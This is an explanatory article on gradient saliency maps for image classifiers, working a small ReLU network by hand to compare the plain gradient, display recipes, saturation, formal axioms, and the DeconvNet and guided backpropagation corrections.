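# Gradient sensitivity maps for neural networks and their three common corrections: ReLU masking, gradient times input, and added noise

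## What a gradient map is and what is said to be wrong with it

A gradient sensitivity map, or saliency map, is a way of explaining one prediction of a neural network. It gives each input, such as a pixel in a photograph, a number for how much the network's output would change if that input changed slightly. Researchers mostly view these numbers as a heatmap with the same layout as the photograph, hoping that the bright pixels are the ones that mattered to the prediction. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made such maps for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and credited an earlier group with a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers.

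The maps often look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the background and only a rough outline of the object. Three corrections are widely used: dropping negative gradients inside the network, multiplying each gradient by its input, and averaging the gradients over copies of the input with random noise added. All three tend to make the maps look cleaner, but it is disputed whether they make them more accurate, partly because the corrections are based on different ideas of what is wrong with the gradient.

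### From the input to the score and back

An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes a score, or logit, for each class it can recognise. It predicts the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Gradient maps usually explain the score rather than the probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the score, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, explain the probability instead, because it depends on all the scores and so also reflects why the network did not pick another label.

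Between the pixels and the score lie layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. In many networks it then applies a ReLU, the function max(0, z), which passes a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A unit with a positive sum is active. Here is a network small enough to work by hand, with three inputs that one can think of as three pixels:

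h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3)
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x1)
score = 2h1 − h2 + h3

The forward pass computes the score from the input. For the input (2, 1, 0), the three sums are 1, 1 and −2, so h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and h3 = 0, and the score is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1.

The partial derivative of the score with respect to x1 is the rate at which the score changes when x1 alone changes slightly. When x1 rises from 2 to 2.01, the score rises from 1 to 1.02, a rate of 2. The gradient is the list of these rates for all the inputs. Estimating it by changing one input at a time would take a separate run of the network for each of the 150,528 input values in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

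Backpropagation, the algorithm developers use to train networks, computes all the rates in one backward pass. In training, it computes the derivative of the error with respect to the weights. For a map, the weights stay fixed and it computes the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, a set of teaching slides from Stanford, reduces the algorithm to multiplying, at each step, the derivative arriving from the output side by the step's local derivative. Where one value feeds several units, the algorithm adds the derivatives that come back from them. The local derivative of a ReLU is 1 if its sum was positive in the forward pass and 0 otherwise, so the derivative passes through only if the unit was active.

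In the small network the derivatives that arrive at the three units are simply their weights in the score:

| Unit | Sum in the forward pass | Derivative arriving | Derivative after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 (active) | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | 1 (active) | −1 | −1 |
| h3 | −2 (inactive) | 1 | 0 |

The remaining step multiplies by the weights between inputs and units:

- x1 enters h1 with weight 1 and h3 with weight −1, which gives 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2.
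- x2 enters h1 with weight −1 and h2 with weight 1, which gives 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3.
- x3 enters h2 and h3 with weight 1 each, which gives (−1) × 1 + 0 × 1 = −1.

The plain gradient is therefore (2, −3, −1). Near this input, the network is exactly the linear function 2x1 − 3x2 − x3, and the gradient is the list of that function's weights. Simonyan and colleagues justify the method by arguing that the size of a weight in a linear model measures how important its pixel is, and that a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model near any given image.

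The gradient's predictions are reliable only near the input. If x2 rises from 1 to 3, the gradient predicts that the score will fall by 6, but the score falls by only 4 because h1 switches off at x2 = 2. The unit h3 contributes nothing to the gradient, though it would start adding to the score if x3 rose above 2.

### From the gradient to a picture

For a photograph, the gradient holds three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), some positive and some negative, over a very wide range. A heatmap usually has one brightness value per pixel. Converting the gradient to a heatmap takes several decisions, which papers do not always report. For example, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the 2013 paper does not disclose how it scaled its maps.

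The sign is the decision with the largest consequences. A positive gradient means that raising the pixel's value raises the score, and a negative one that lowering it does. *A matter of attitude* (2023) objects that taking absolute values merges these two sets of pixels, and proposes a separate map for each. With the gradient of the small network, the common recipes give quite different pictures:

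| Display of (2, −3, −1) | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, divided by the largest magnitude | 0.67 | −1 | −0.33 |
| Absolute, divided by the largest magnitude | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Absolute, stretched so the smallest is 0 and the largest 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive values only, divided by the largest | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel x2 is the brightest in both absolute displays but black in the positive one. Stretching also turns x3 black, although the score responds to it. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explanation methods on two families of image classifiers, takes absolute values and stretches every heatmap this way before scoring it, so that the methods' different numerical scales do not affect the comparison.

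There is a decent argument for dropping the gradient's sign, though Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that whether to do so depends on the images. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, absolute values gave clearer maps. Smilkov and colleagues suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, but the network should classify both as balls.

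But two different networks can produce clear maps that look alike. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer. They tested several methods, including gradient times input and integrated gradients, a related method that averages the gradient along a line from a baseline image to the real one. The maps from these two methods still strongly resembled the originals when compared by absolute value, but when the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had changed.

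Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of that study, attribute the apparent resemblance to the absolute value, at least for integrated gradients on MNIST. They add that scaling each map separately to the full range of brightness discards its magnitude. The same happens in the small network, where doubling the three output weights changes the gradient to (4, −6, −2) but leaves every row of the table above unchanged.

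For colour images, the gradients of the three channels have to be combined into one value per pixel, and there are several ways to do this. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude, which gives 3. PAIR's *Saliency Library*, a software package from a Google group, sums absolute values for its greyscale display, which gives 6, and signed values for its two-colour display, which gives 0. Captum, a package from Meta, shows absolute values by default but sums the channels first, so the pixel gets a 0 and looks the same as one with no gradient.

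Then there are outliers. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and if the largest one sets the top of the scale, the map may be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) adopts their recipe and spells out the order: take absolute values, sum over the colour channels, cap, and scale to between 0 and 1. If g is a pixel's summed absolute gradient and P99 the 99th percentile of g over the image, the brightness is

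min(g, P99) / P99.

Sundararajan and colleagues measured the effect of capping on an integrated gradients map for a photograph of a fireboat. Without a cap, a viewer sees roughly the 500 strongest pixels, which hold only 7.7% of the map's total magnitude. The pixels needed to reach 75% of the total include some that are 25 times weaker than the strongest. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, these weaker pixels get a level of about 10, which looks black. Capping at the 99th percentile cuts the ratio from 25 to 5 and raises their level to about 50, which is visible, but it also makes the top 1% of pixels look alike. The same long tail appeared in gradient times input and in guided backpropagation, one of the methods that drop negative gradients.

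Captum's default cap flattens the strongest pixels that together make up 2% of the total magnitude, rather than the strongest 1% of pixels, as the 99th percentile does. On a map like the fireboat's, that means fewer than 500 pixels, whereas the 99th percentile flattens about 10,000 in a million-pixel image, so two people who both report that they "clipped outliers" may be showing rather different maps.

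Making more of the map visible does not always make it more useful. In the same study, five ophthalmologists compared capped and uncapped maps for a network that detects diabetic eye disease, using 87 retinal photographs, each judged by two of the doctors. The capped maps used the 95th percentile and blacked out the lowest 30%. The doctors preferred the uncapped maps about two to one. The uncapped maps missed important features more often, but the capped maps more often highlighted irrelevant ones. The underlying numbers were identical in both. The experiment measured which picture the doctors found helpful, and they had no way of knowing which features the network used.

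### Three complaints about the plain gradient

No display setting reliably removes the specks. Smilkov and colleagues show a map for a photograph of a gazelle in which the bright pixels only roughly match the regions a person would pick out. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) calls visual noise the major challenge with such maps. There are three main diagnoses of the problem.

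According to *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), negative signals clutter the map because they belong to units that lower the activation being visualised. The idea goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which aimed to show which image patterns excite a given unit.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) argue in *Not Just a Black Box* that sensitivity is the wrong quantity to map, because an inactive ReLU has a gradient of zero but can still carry information. They argue that a map should instead show how much each input contributes to the score, and they treat gradient times input as a first approximation of that contribution.

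Smilkov and colleagues argue that the gradient fluctuates at small scales and can change sharply between two images that no person could tell apart, so the average gradient over nearby images is more meaningful than the gradient at a single image.

These diagnoses do not fit together well. Even for the small network, people who hold them would disagree about whether the −1 that arrives at h2 is clutter or the reason why raising x3 lowers the score, and about whether x3, whose value is 0, should get any credit for the score. In a photograph, they could also disagree about whether the specks are noise. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the specks may be a faithful description, and that pixels scattered over the image may really be central to the network's decision.

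Inspecting the maps more closely will not settle this, because nobody has a ground truth for what a correct explanation would be, as the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* points out. Researchers have had to use indirect tests instead. They check whether the map changes when they scramble the network's weights or ask about a different class, whether the score drops when they remove the bright pixels, and whether the map highlights evidence they planted. They also ask whether findings from image classifiers hold for language models, whose inputs are words.

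## The case for the plain gradient

The plain gradient exactly measures one narrow property, the sensitivity of a network's output to slight changes in its input. Its defenders argue that many complaints about it come from people who wanted to measure something else.

### From pruning inputs to explaining predictions

In the 1990s, researchers used derivatives to find inputs that a small network could do without. Removing an irrelevant input makes the network simpler and often better. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020), a paper on a software package for sensitivity analysis, credits this idea to several groups, including Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete in 1994. The term "saliency map" is about as old. Morch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) applied maps of that name to PET scans in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*.

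Pruning requires one score per input for a whole dataset, and a common choice is the average of the squared derivatives over all samples. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) points out that this average can mislead, because it gives a low rank to an input that matters a lot in a few cases. For example, an input whose derivative is 3 on one sample in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a mean square of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for an input whose derivative is always 0.5.

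Squares can also explain a single prediction, and *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) uses them this way for text. In the small network from the previous section, which has the gradient (2, −3, −1) at the input (2, 1, 0), the squares are 4, 9 and 1. They add up to 14, the squared length of the gradient, so they can be summed over a group of inputs, such as the many numbers that represent one word. Squaring discards the sign and exaggerates the differences, giving x2 64% of the total, compared with 50% for absolute values. The total measures how steep the score is, which, according to the 2016 paper, is not directly related to the amount of evidence for a category.

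In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) objected that neural network researchers looked only at whole datasets. They proposed explaining each prediction by the gradient of the class probability at that input. Their main test used 6,512 chemical compounds, some of them mutagenic (able to cause mutations in DNA). They described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained a Gaussian process classifier (a probabilistic model, not a neural network) on 2,000 compounds and computed gradients for the other 4,512.

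Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic had positive gradients, and the exception appeared in very few compounds. All five substructures known to counteract toxicity had negative gradients. The gradients also reflected the known immunity of steroids to the effect of epoxides, one of the toxic substructures. Among compounds with epoxides, the epoxide gradient was positive for almost all non-steroids and just below zero for almost all steroids.

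This is good evidence that gradients can recover what a model has learned, but the conditions were favourable. The model was smooth, it had 142 meaningful inputs rather than 150,000 pixels, and Baehrens and colleagues mostly judged gradients pooled over many compounds. Chemists who modify drugs also want to know what would happen if they added a substructure, which is close to what a gradient measures.

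In another of their tests, on handwritten twos and eights, the gradients marked blank areas where extra ink would make a two look more like an eight. A missing stroke is a reasonable part of the explanation for why a digit is a two, even though the image is blank there.

Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to deep image classifiers. They expected the pixels where a small change affects the score most to lie on the object. To draw boxes around objects, they used a colour-based algorithm to extend the bright pixels in each map to a whole region. In a 2013 competition, their boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object locations. Their network was trained only on class labels, so the gradient evidently carries a fair amount of information about where the object is. The maps they published were not quite plain gradients, because each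 was the average of ten maps, for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.

### What the gradient gets right

If d is a small change to the input x, and g is the gradient at x, then

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g1d1 + g2d2 + … + gndn.

Where the gradient exists, it gives the best local linear approximation of the network's output, the only one whose error shrinks faster than the change in the input. In a ReLU network, the error is zero until the change is large enough to switch a unit on or off.

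This makes the gradient easy to check. In the small network, the gradient for x2 is −3, so raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 should lower the score by 0.3. Running the network gives h1 = 0.9, h2 = 1.1 and h3 = 0, and the score falls from 1 to 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7, as predicted. With the other inputs fixed, the prediction is exact for any x2 between 0 and 2. Unlike checks of most claims about heatmaps, this one does not require a ground truth for good explanations.

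The gradient also describes the effect of changing several inputs at once. Among all changes of a given small size, the one in the direction of the gradient raises the score the most. In the small network, a step of length 0.1 in that direction raises the score by about 0.37, while the best single-input step of that length, lowering x2, raises it by 0.3.

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, whatever the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call gradients the natural analogue of a linear model's coefficients. But they add that practitioners who debug linear models usually inspect each coefficient multiplied by the input's value, which supports gradient times input rather than the plain gradient. Weights also depend on the input's units. A derivative per metre is 100 times the derivative per centimetre, so Pizarroso and colleagues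 advise putting all inputs on a common scale first. This matters less for photographs, whose pixels already share a scale.

Another argument is that the gradient depends only on the function the network computes, not on how the network is built. Suppose a developer replaces h1, which has weight 2 in the score, with two identical copies that have weights 3 and −1. The score stays the same for every input. In the backward pass, the two copies receive derivatives of 3 and −1, which add up to 2 at x1, so the gradient stays the same too. If the backward pass dropped the −1, x1 would get 3 instead of 2.

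Sundararajan and colleagues consider this property essential because a network often has more weights than it needs to represent a function, and training may reach any of several equivalent settings. An explanation should not depend on which one it reached. However, someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer internally may care about the differences between these settings, which the gradient cannot reveal.

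The property holds only for identical functions. Pizarroso and colleagues overstate this when they write that any network that predicts precisely enough will have the same derivatives, regardless of its structure and training. The functions x and x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1 while the slope of the second swings between −9 and 11. If trained networks have ripples like these, an exact gradient will include them. Whether they count as noise is a separate dispute.

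### Saturation, and the defenders' reply

The main objection is that the gradient can be zero for an input that clearly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2, the ReLU's input is −1, so the ReLU is inactive and the gradient is 0. A gradient map would give x no importance, even though changing x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

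*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines saturation as this flattening of the model's output around the input. Saturation does not require a ReLU. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that classifies explanation methods by their mathematical assumptions, uses the smooth function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1.

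In a real network, some inputs may be saturated while others are not, so the map can be misleading rather than just blank. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, gradients then concentrate on irrelevant features. They support this by visually comparing maps for sample photographs, a judgment that depends on what the viewer considers relevant.

Baehrens and colleagues had already acknowledged a version of this problem. If a class forms a cluster in the middle of the data, its probability peaks at the centre of the cluster, where the gradient is zero. They suggested using second derivatives at such points. These can show that an input matters, but not in which direction. They conceded that this remedy fails where the function is completely flat, as f is at x = 2, because the second derivatives are also zero.

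Defenders of the plain gradient reply that sensitivity and contribution are different questions. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) draws this distinction clearly, although it favours methods that measure contribution. It says that for a network that detects cars, the gradient explains what would make an image more or less of a car, not what makes it a car. At x = 2, zero is the correct sensitivity, since moving x to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves f at 1.

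An input's contribution to the score is defined only relative to a baseline. The input x = 2 contributed 1 to the score compared with x = 0, but nothing compared with x = 1.5. Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence for the function x1 × x2 at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients split the credit equally if the baseline is (0, 0) but give all of it to x2 if the baseline is (1, 0). The plain gradient at that input is (1, 1) and doesn't depend on a baseline.

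The reply is sound, but it defends the gradient only for a narrower use. A doctor who asks why a network flagged a scan usually wants to know what contributed to the result, which the 2017 tutorial calls the more basic question. People can also still mistake a dark region of a gradient map for one the network ignored. The network may have relied on that region so heavily that small changes to it don't affect the output.

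### Formal properties

Because there is no ground truth, researchers often compare methods by the formal properties, or axioms, that they satisfy. Sarpong and Commey's survey gives this profile for the plain gradient:

| Property | What it requires | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-(b), or dummy | An input that the function does not depend on gets zero | Meets it |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same map | Meets it |
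| Linearity | The map of a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their maps | Meets it |
| Continuity | A tiny change to the input never makes the map jump | Depends on the network |
| Sensitivity-(a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their scores differ, that feature gets a non-zero value | Fails |
| Completeness | The values add up to the score minus the baseline's score | Fails |

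The small network illustrates two of these entries. Its gradient components add up to 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, but completeness requires a total of 1, the difference between the network's score of 1 and the all-zero baseline's score of 0. Continuity fails when x2 rises past 2, because h1 switches off and the gradient jumps from (2, −3, −1) to (0, −1, −1).

The survey treats the signed gradient and its absolute value as one method, but only the signed gradient satisfies linearity. If an input has gradients of 3 and −3 in two networks, its gradient in their sum is 0, while the absolute values add up to 6. The survey also doesn't list the gradient as satisfying symmetry, the requirement that two interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal importance, and gives no reason. This looks like a mistake, since the partial derivatives of such inputs are equal wherever the gradient exists. One passage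 also cites the raw gradient as satisfying sensitivity-(a), which contradicts the survey's own table and the saturation example.

Failing completeness is a serious flaw in a measure of contribution but not in a measure of sensitivity, because rates of change need not add up to a score. Satisfying more axioms does not guarantee a better map either. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) regard such axioms as necessary and desirable but caution that they may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful or useful.

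### Logit or probability

Anyone using the plain gradient must still decide which output to differentiate. Baehrens and colleagues used the probability. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit. They gave their reason while discussing artificial images generated to maximise a class's output, and made no separate argument for using the logit in maps.

The two choices can give very different maps. If S_k is the logit of class k and p_k its probability, differentiating the softmax gives

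∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c × (∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ_k p_k ∂S_k/∂x_i).

The sum is the average of the class logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. An input that raises every logit by the same amount therefore has a value of zero in the probability map, however strongly it affects the logit of class c.

Suppose the small network's score is the logit for "cat", and the only other class, "dog", has the logit 2x1 − 3x2. At the input (2, 1, 0) both logits are 1, so both probabilities are 0.5. The gradient of the cat logit is (2, −3, −1), as before. The gradient of the cat probability is

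0.5 × 0.5 × [(2, −3, −1) − (2, −3, 0)] = (0, 0, −0.25).

Pixel x3 has the weakest gradient in the logit map but is the only one that appears in the probability map. Both maps are correct. Raising x2 lowers the cat logit, but it lowers the dog logit just as much.

The example also shows a gap in the argument from implementation invariance. If a developer subtracts 2x1 − 3x2 from both logits, the probabilities stay the same for every input, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. But the gradient of the cat logit becomes (0, 0, −1). Two classifiers that always give the same probabilities can have different logit maps, so "the function that the network computes" is well defined only once someone has chosen which output to explain.

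The probability map avoids this problem but saturates more easily. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is the difference between the logit gradients multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Scaling each heatmap to full brightness hides the shrinkage. Without scaling, an average of probability gradients over many images mostly reflects the images for which p was not close to 0 or 1.

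## Dropping negative gradients at ReLU units

People drop negative gradients at ReLU units so that the map shows what activates the units behind a prediction. They regard signals that would lower a unit's activity as clutter, so they set them to zero in the backward pass. DeconvNet (2013) zeroes the gradient at a ReLU if the value arriving from the output side is negative. Guided backpropagation (2014) also zeroes it if the unit was inactive in the forward pass. Both methods were designed mainly to find out what the units inside a network respond to, and others later used them to explain predictions.

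### DeconvNet

An image classifier's first layer works directly on pixels, so researchers can display its weights as small pictures. This doesn't work for higher layers. Zeiler and Fergus developed DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to show which image patterns excite the units there. The units form feature maps, grids in which every unit applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at a different position in the image. DeconvNet starts from one strongly active unit, sets the rest of its layer to zero and works back to the pixels, repeating three steps at each layer:

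1. Unpool. Many networks contain max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The forward pass records where these maxima were. DeconvNet puts the signal back at those positions and leaves zeros elsewhere.
2. Rectify. It sets negative values to zero.
3. Filter. It applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to carry the signal to the layer below.

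Zeiler and Fergus originally used the second step to keep the signal a valid reconstruction of the layer's activations, not to remove clutter. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so they argued that a valid reconstruction should not contain any either.

The method was useful for its original purpose. The image patches that most strongly activated one feature map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to grass in the background. Reconstructions from the second layer of an earlier network contained artefacts, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the large steps between filter positions in the first layer. Halving the steps and shrinking the filters removed the artefacts and improved the network's accuracy.

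They also showed, for three photographs, that a feature map's activity dropped sharply when a grey square covered the part of the photograph that appeared in the reconstruction. This is decent evidence that DeconvNet finds the region that excites a feature map, but finding that region is a more modest task than explaining why a network chose a class.

Simonyan and colleagues then showed that DeconvNet is almost the same as ordinary backpropagation. Both methods apply the flipped filters to go back through a convolutional layer and restore values to the recorded positions to go back through max-pooling. They differ only at the ReLU.

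### Guided backpropagation

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg and colleagues replaced max-pooling layers with convolutions that move in larger steps, without losing accuracy on several benchmarks. Without max-pooling, DeconvNet had no positions to record, so in theory it could show what a unit had learned without reference to any image. This worked for the first three layers, but for higher layers it produced no sharp, recognisable structure. They attribute this to higher units responding to many variations of a pattern, so that no single picture represents what a unit has learned. They concluded that the reconstruction had to be tied to a particular image.

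Ordinary backpropagation already depends on the image, because it blocks the signal at units that the image did not activate. Springenberg and colleagues therefore combined it with DeconvNet, blocking the signal wherever the unit's sum or the arriving gradient was negative. They called this guided backpropagation because the higher layers provide an additional "guidance signal". They also noted that neither DeconvNet nor their own method computes a true gradient.

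### The three rules side by side

Let z be a unit's sum in the forward pass and R the derivative that arrives at the unit in the backward pass. The unit passes on:

- plain gradient: R if z > 0, otherwise 0
- DeconvNet: R if R > 0, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

The small network from the earlier sections has the score 2h1 − h2 + h3, with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3) and h3 = ReLU(x3 − x1). At the input (2, 1, 0), h1 and h2 are active and h3 is not. The derivatives arriving at h1, h2 and h3 are 2, −1 and 1.

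| Rule | Passed on by h1 | Passed on by h2 | Passed on by h3 | Map for (x1, x2, x3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | −1 | 0 | (2, −3, −1) |
| DeconvNet | 2 | 0 | 1 | (1, −2, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, −2, 0) |

DeconvNet drops h2, which is active but lowers the score, and includes h3, which is inactive and adds nothing to the score. Including h3 lowers the value for x1 from 2 to 1 and raises the value for x3 from 0 to 1, because x1 enters h3 with weight −1 and x3 with weight 1. Guided backpropagation drops both h2 and h3, so only h1 determines its map.

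Neither the guided map nor the DeconvNet map gives the derivative of the score. If x3 rises from 0 to 0.1, h2 rises to 1.1 and the score falls from 1 to 0.9, as the plain gradient predicts. The guided map implies that the score stays at 1, and the DeconvNet map implies that it rises to 1.1.

The guided map is, however, the exact gradient of a different network, in which h2 is fixed at its current value of 1. In deeper networks too, guided backpropagation gives the gradient that the network would have if every unit that received a negative signal were fixed at its current value. Which units are fixed depends on the image and the class, so two guided maps generally describe two different altered networks. DeconvNet also treats inactive units as if they were active. Only its rule lets a unit that no image ever activates pass credit to the pixels.

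Guided backpropagation suppresses negative gradients in addition to what standard backpropagation does. DeconvNet also suppresses them, but it ignores whether the unit was active. Descriptions of DeconvNet often get this wrong. Sarpong and Commey, for example, write that both methods add the suppression to standard backpropagation. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), which introduces a related method called RectGrad, expresses the guided rule as a single condition, that the unit's activation multiplied by the arriving gradient must be positive.

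Both maps in the example still contain a negative value, −2 for x2, because the backward pass applies the last filter after the last ReLU, and a filter can have negative weights. Here x2 enters h1 with weight −1, so h1's positive signal of 2 becomes −2 at the pixel. A display of absolute values would show x1 and x2 as equally bright in the guided map, although x1 excites h1 and x2 inhibits it. Showing only what excites the units therefore also requires dropping the negative pixels at the end.

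Users also have to decide which ReLUs to apply the rule to. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested two versions of each method, one that changes every ReLU in the network and one that changes only those in the convolutional layers.

### Features that are present and features that are absent

*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Joshi and Guerzhoy, 2023) argues for ignoring negative gradients. A pixel can have a large gradient for two reasons. It may activate a feature that activates a higher feature, and so on up to the output, or it may influence the output by suppressing a feature along the way, which makes it evidence that the feature is absent. Any photograph lacks far more features than it contains, so the paper argues that including evidence of absence in a map makes little sense. A pixel should be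 highlighted only if a chain of active units connects it to the output and every link in the chain is positive.

Joshi and Guerzhoy used a variant of guided backpropagation on a network that determines which way up a photograph is. The network was right for 98.5% of the images in a standard collection, compared with 92.4% for the best earlier method. For one indoor photograph, the map highlighted the outline of a light fixture. For an upside-down photograph that the network classified as upright, the map highlighted a wine glass, which suggests that the network had mistaken the glass for a hanging lamp. Joshi and Guerzhoy call their interpretations speculative, and they did not cover the glass to see whether the prediction changed.

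The argument has two weaknesses. First, the rule removes more than evidence of absence. In the small network, h2 is active, so its feature is present, and that feature counts against the class. Someone who wants to know why the correct class got a low score would need to see it.

The other is that the absence of a feature can decide the output, as when a missing stroke distinguishes a two from an eight. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which the previous section used to illustrate saturation, is an extreme case. Between x = 0 and x = 1, f rises as fast as x, because increasing x suppresses a unit that lowers f. The plain gradient there is (−1) × (−1) = 1. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both discard the first −1, so they assign zero to x at every value, although x is the only input. The plain gradient is zero only where f is flat.

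Sundararajan and colleagues also conclude that both methods can give zero to an input that matters, but they say this is because both pass a signal through a ReLU only if it was on. That is true of guided backpropagation but not of DeconvNet, which fails on f because the arriving derivative is negative. Both methods also violate implementation invariance, as the earlier example with two copies of h1 showed.

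### Why DeconvNet needs the pooling positions

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation get information about the image from both the pattern of active ReLUs and the recorded pooling positions. DeconvNet gets it only from the pooling positions, so without them its backward pass from a given unit would be the same for every image.

Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their network after training to compare the methods fairly. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the recorded positions, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. Adding the pooling late may have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network trained with max-pooling, and guided backpropagation still gave the cleaner pictures.

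Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why max pooling helps DeconvNet so much. The largest value in a pooling window usually belongs to an active unit, because inactive units output zero. Sending the signal back only to the units with the largest values therefore has nearly the same effect as sending it only to active units, which makes DeconvNet approximate guided backpropagation. The approximation fails in some places, for instance where a window has no active units but pooling still sends the signal to one of its units. Nie and colleagues suggest that such mismatches may cause the odd texture in DeconvNet's maps. More seriously, they argue that both methods partly reconstruct the input image whatever the class.

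The pooling positions contain a lot of information about the image. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct an image from a classifier's output plus some of the information recorded in the forward pass. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the pooling positions than with the pattern of active ReLUs, and using both reduced it by another 15%.

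### Sharper pictures

Nearly everyone who compares the maps by eye agrees that guided backpropagation makes them sharper and cleaner. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) names relatively high resolution as the main strength of both methods. The size of the improvement varies. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) shows an example from a 34-layer network in which the guided map is only slightly sharper than the plain gradient.

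Mahendran and Vedaldi compared eight versions of the backward pass to find where the sharpness comes from. The edges of objects appeared only in versions that dropped negative signals. Blocking inactive units as well made the pictures considerably sharper, while using the recorded pooling positions helped only a little. One version of the guided rule ignored those positions and put each value back in the centre of its window, and its pictures arguably still looked crisper than DeconvNet's.

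They then tested whether the sharper maps located objects better. They used each map as the starting point for GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its background, on 4,276 photographs in which people had marked the main object. The score is the area shared by the predicted and marked regions, divided by the total area they cover. They had independently reinvented guided backpropagation, which they called DeSaliNet.

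| Starting map | Overlap, AlexNet | Overlap, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Guided rule (DeSaliNet) | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| DeconvNet | 48.3% | 48.2% |

DeconvNet barely beat a fixed blob, the same for every photograph, which scored 46.3%. The guided maps were much sharper than the plain gradient but no better for this purpose. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that GrabCut works better with diffuse maps, since a map that concentrates on an object's edges can leave holes in the middle. The test is therefore a little unfair to guided backpropagation, but it shows that a map can become much clearer to people without becoming more useful for finding the object.

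Smilkov and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and their own method, SmoothGrad, on a random sample of 200 photographs. Guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps of the four, but it was prone to failure, especially when the background was uniform. SmoothGrad helped most on those images. Averaging guided backpropagation maps over noisy copies of each photograph made the maps more coherent.

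Smilkov and colleagues also used photographs that contained two objects, such as a cat and a dog. For each photograph they made one map per class, scaled both to between 0 and 1, and subtracted one from the other. A good method should show each object in a different colour. Guided backpropagation separated the objects worst, and they could not explain why. They judged the maps by eye and had invented a competing method, so their findings deserve some caution, but other researchers have also found that guided maps for different classes look alike.

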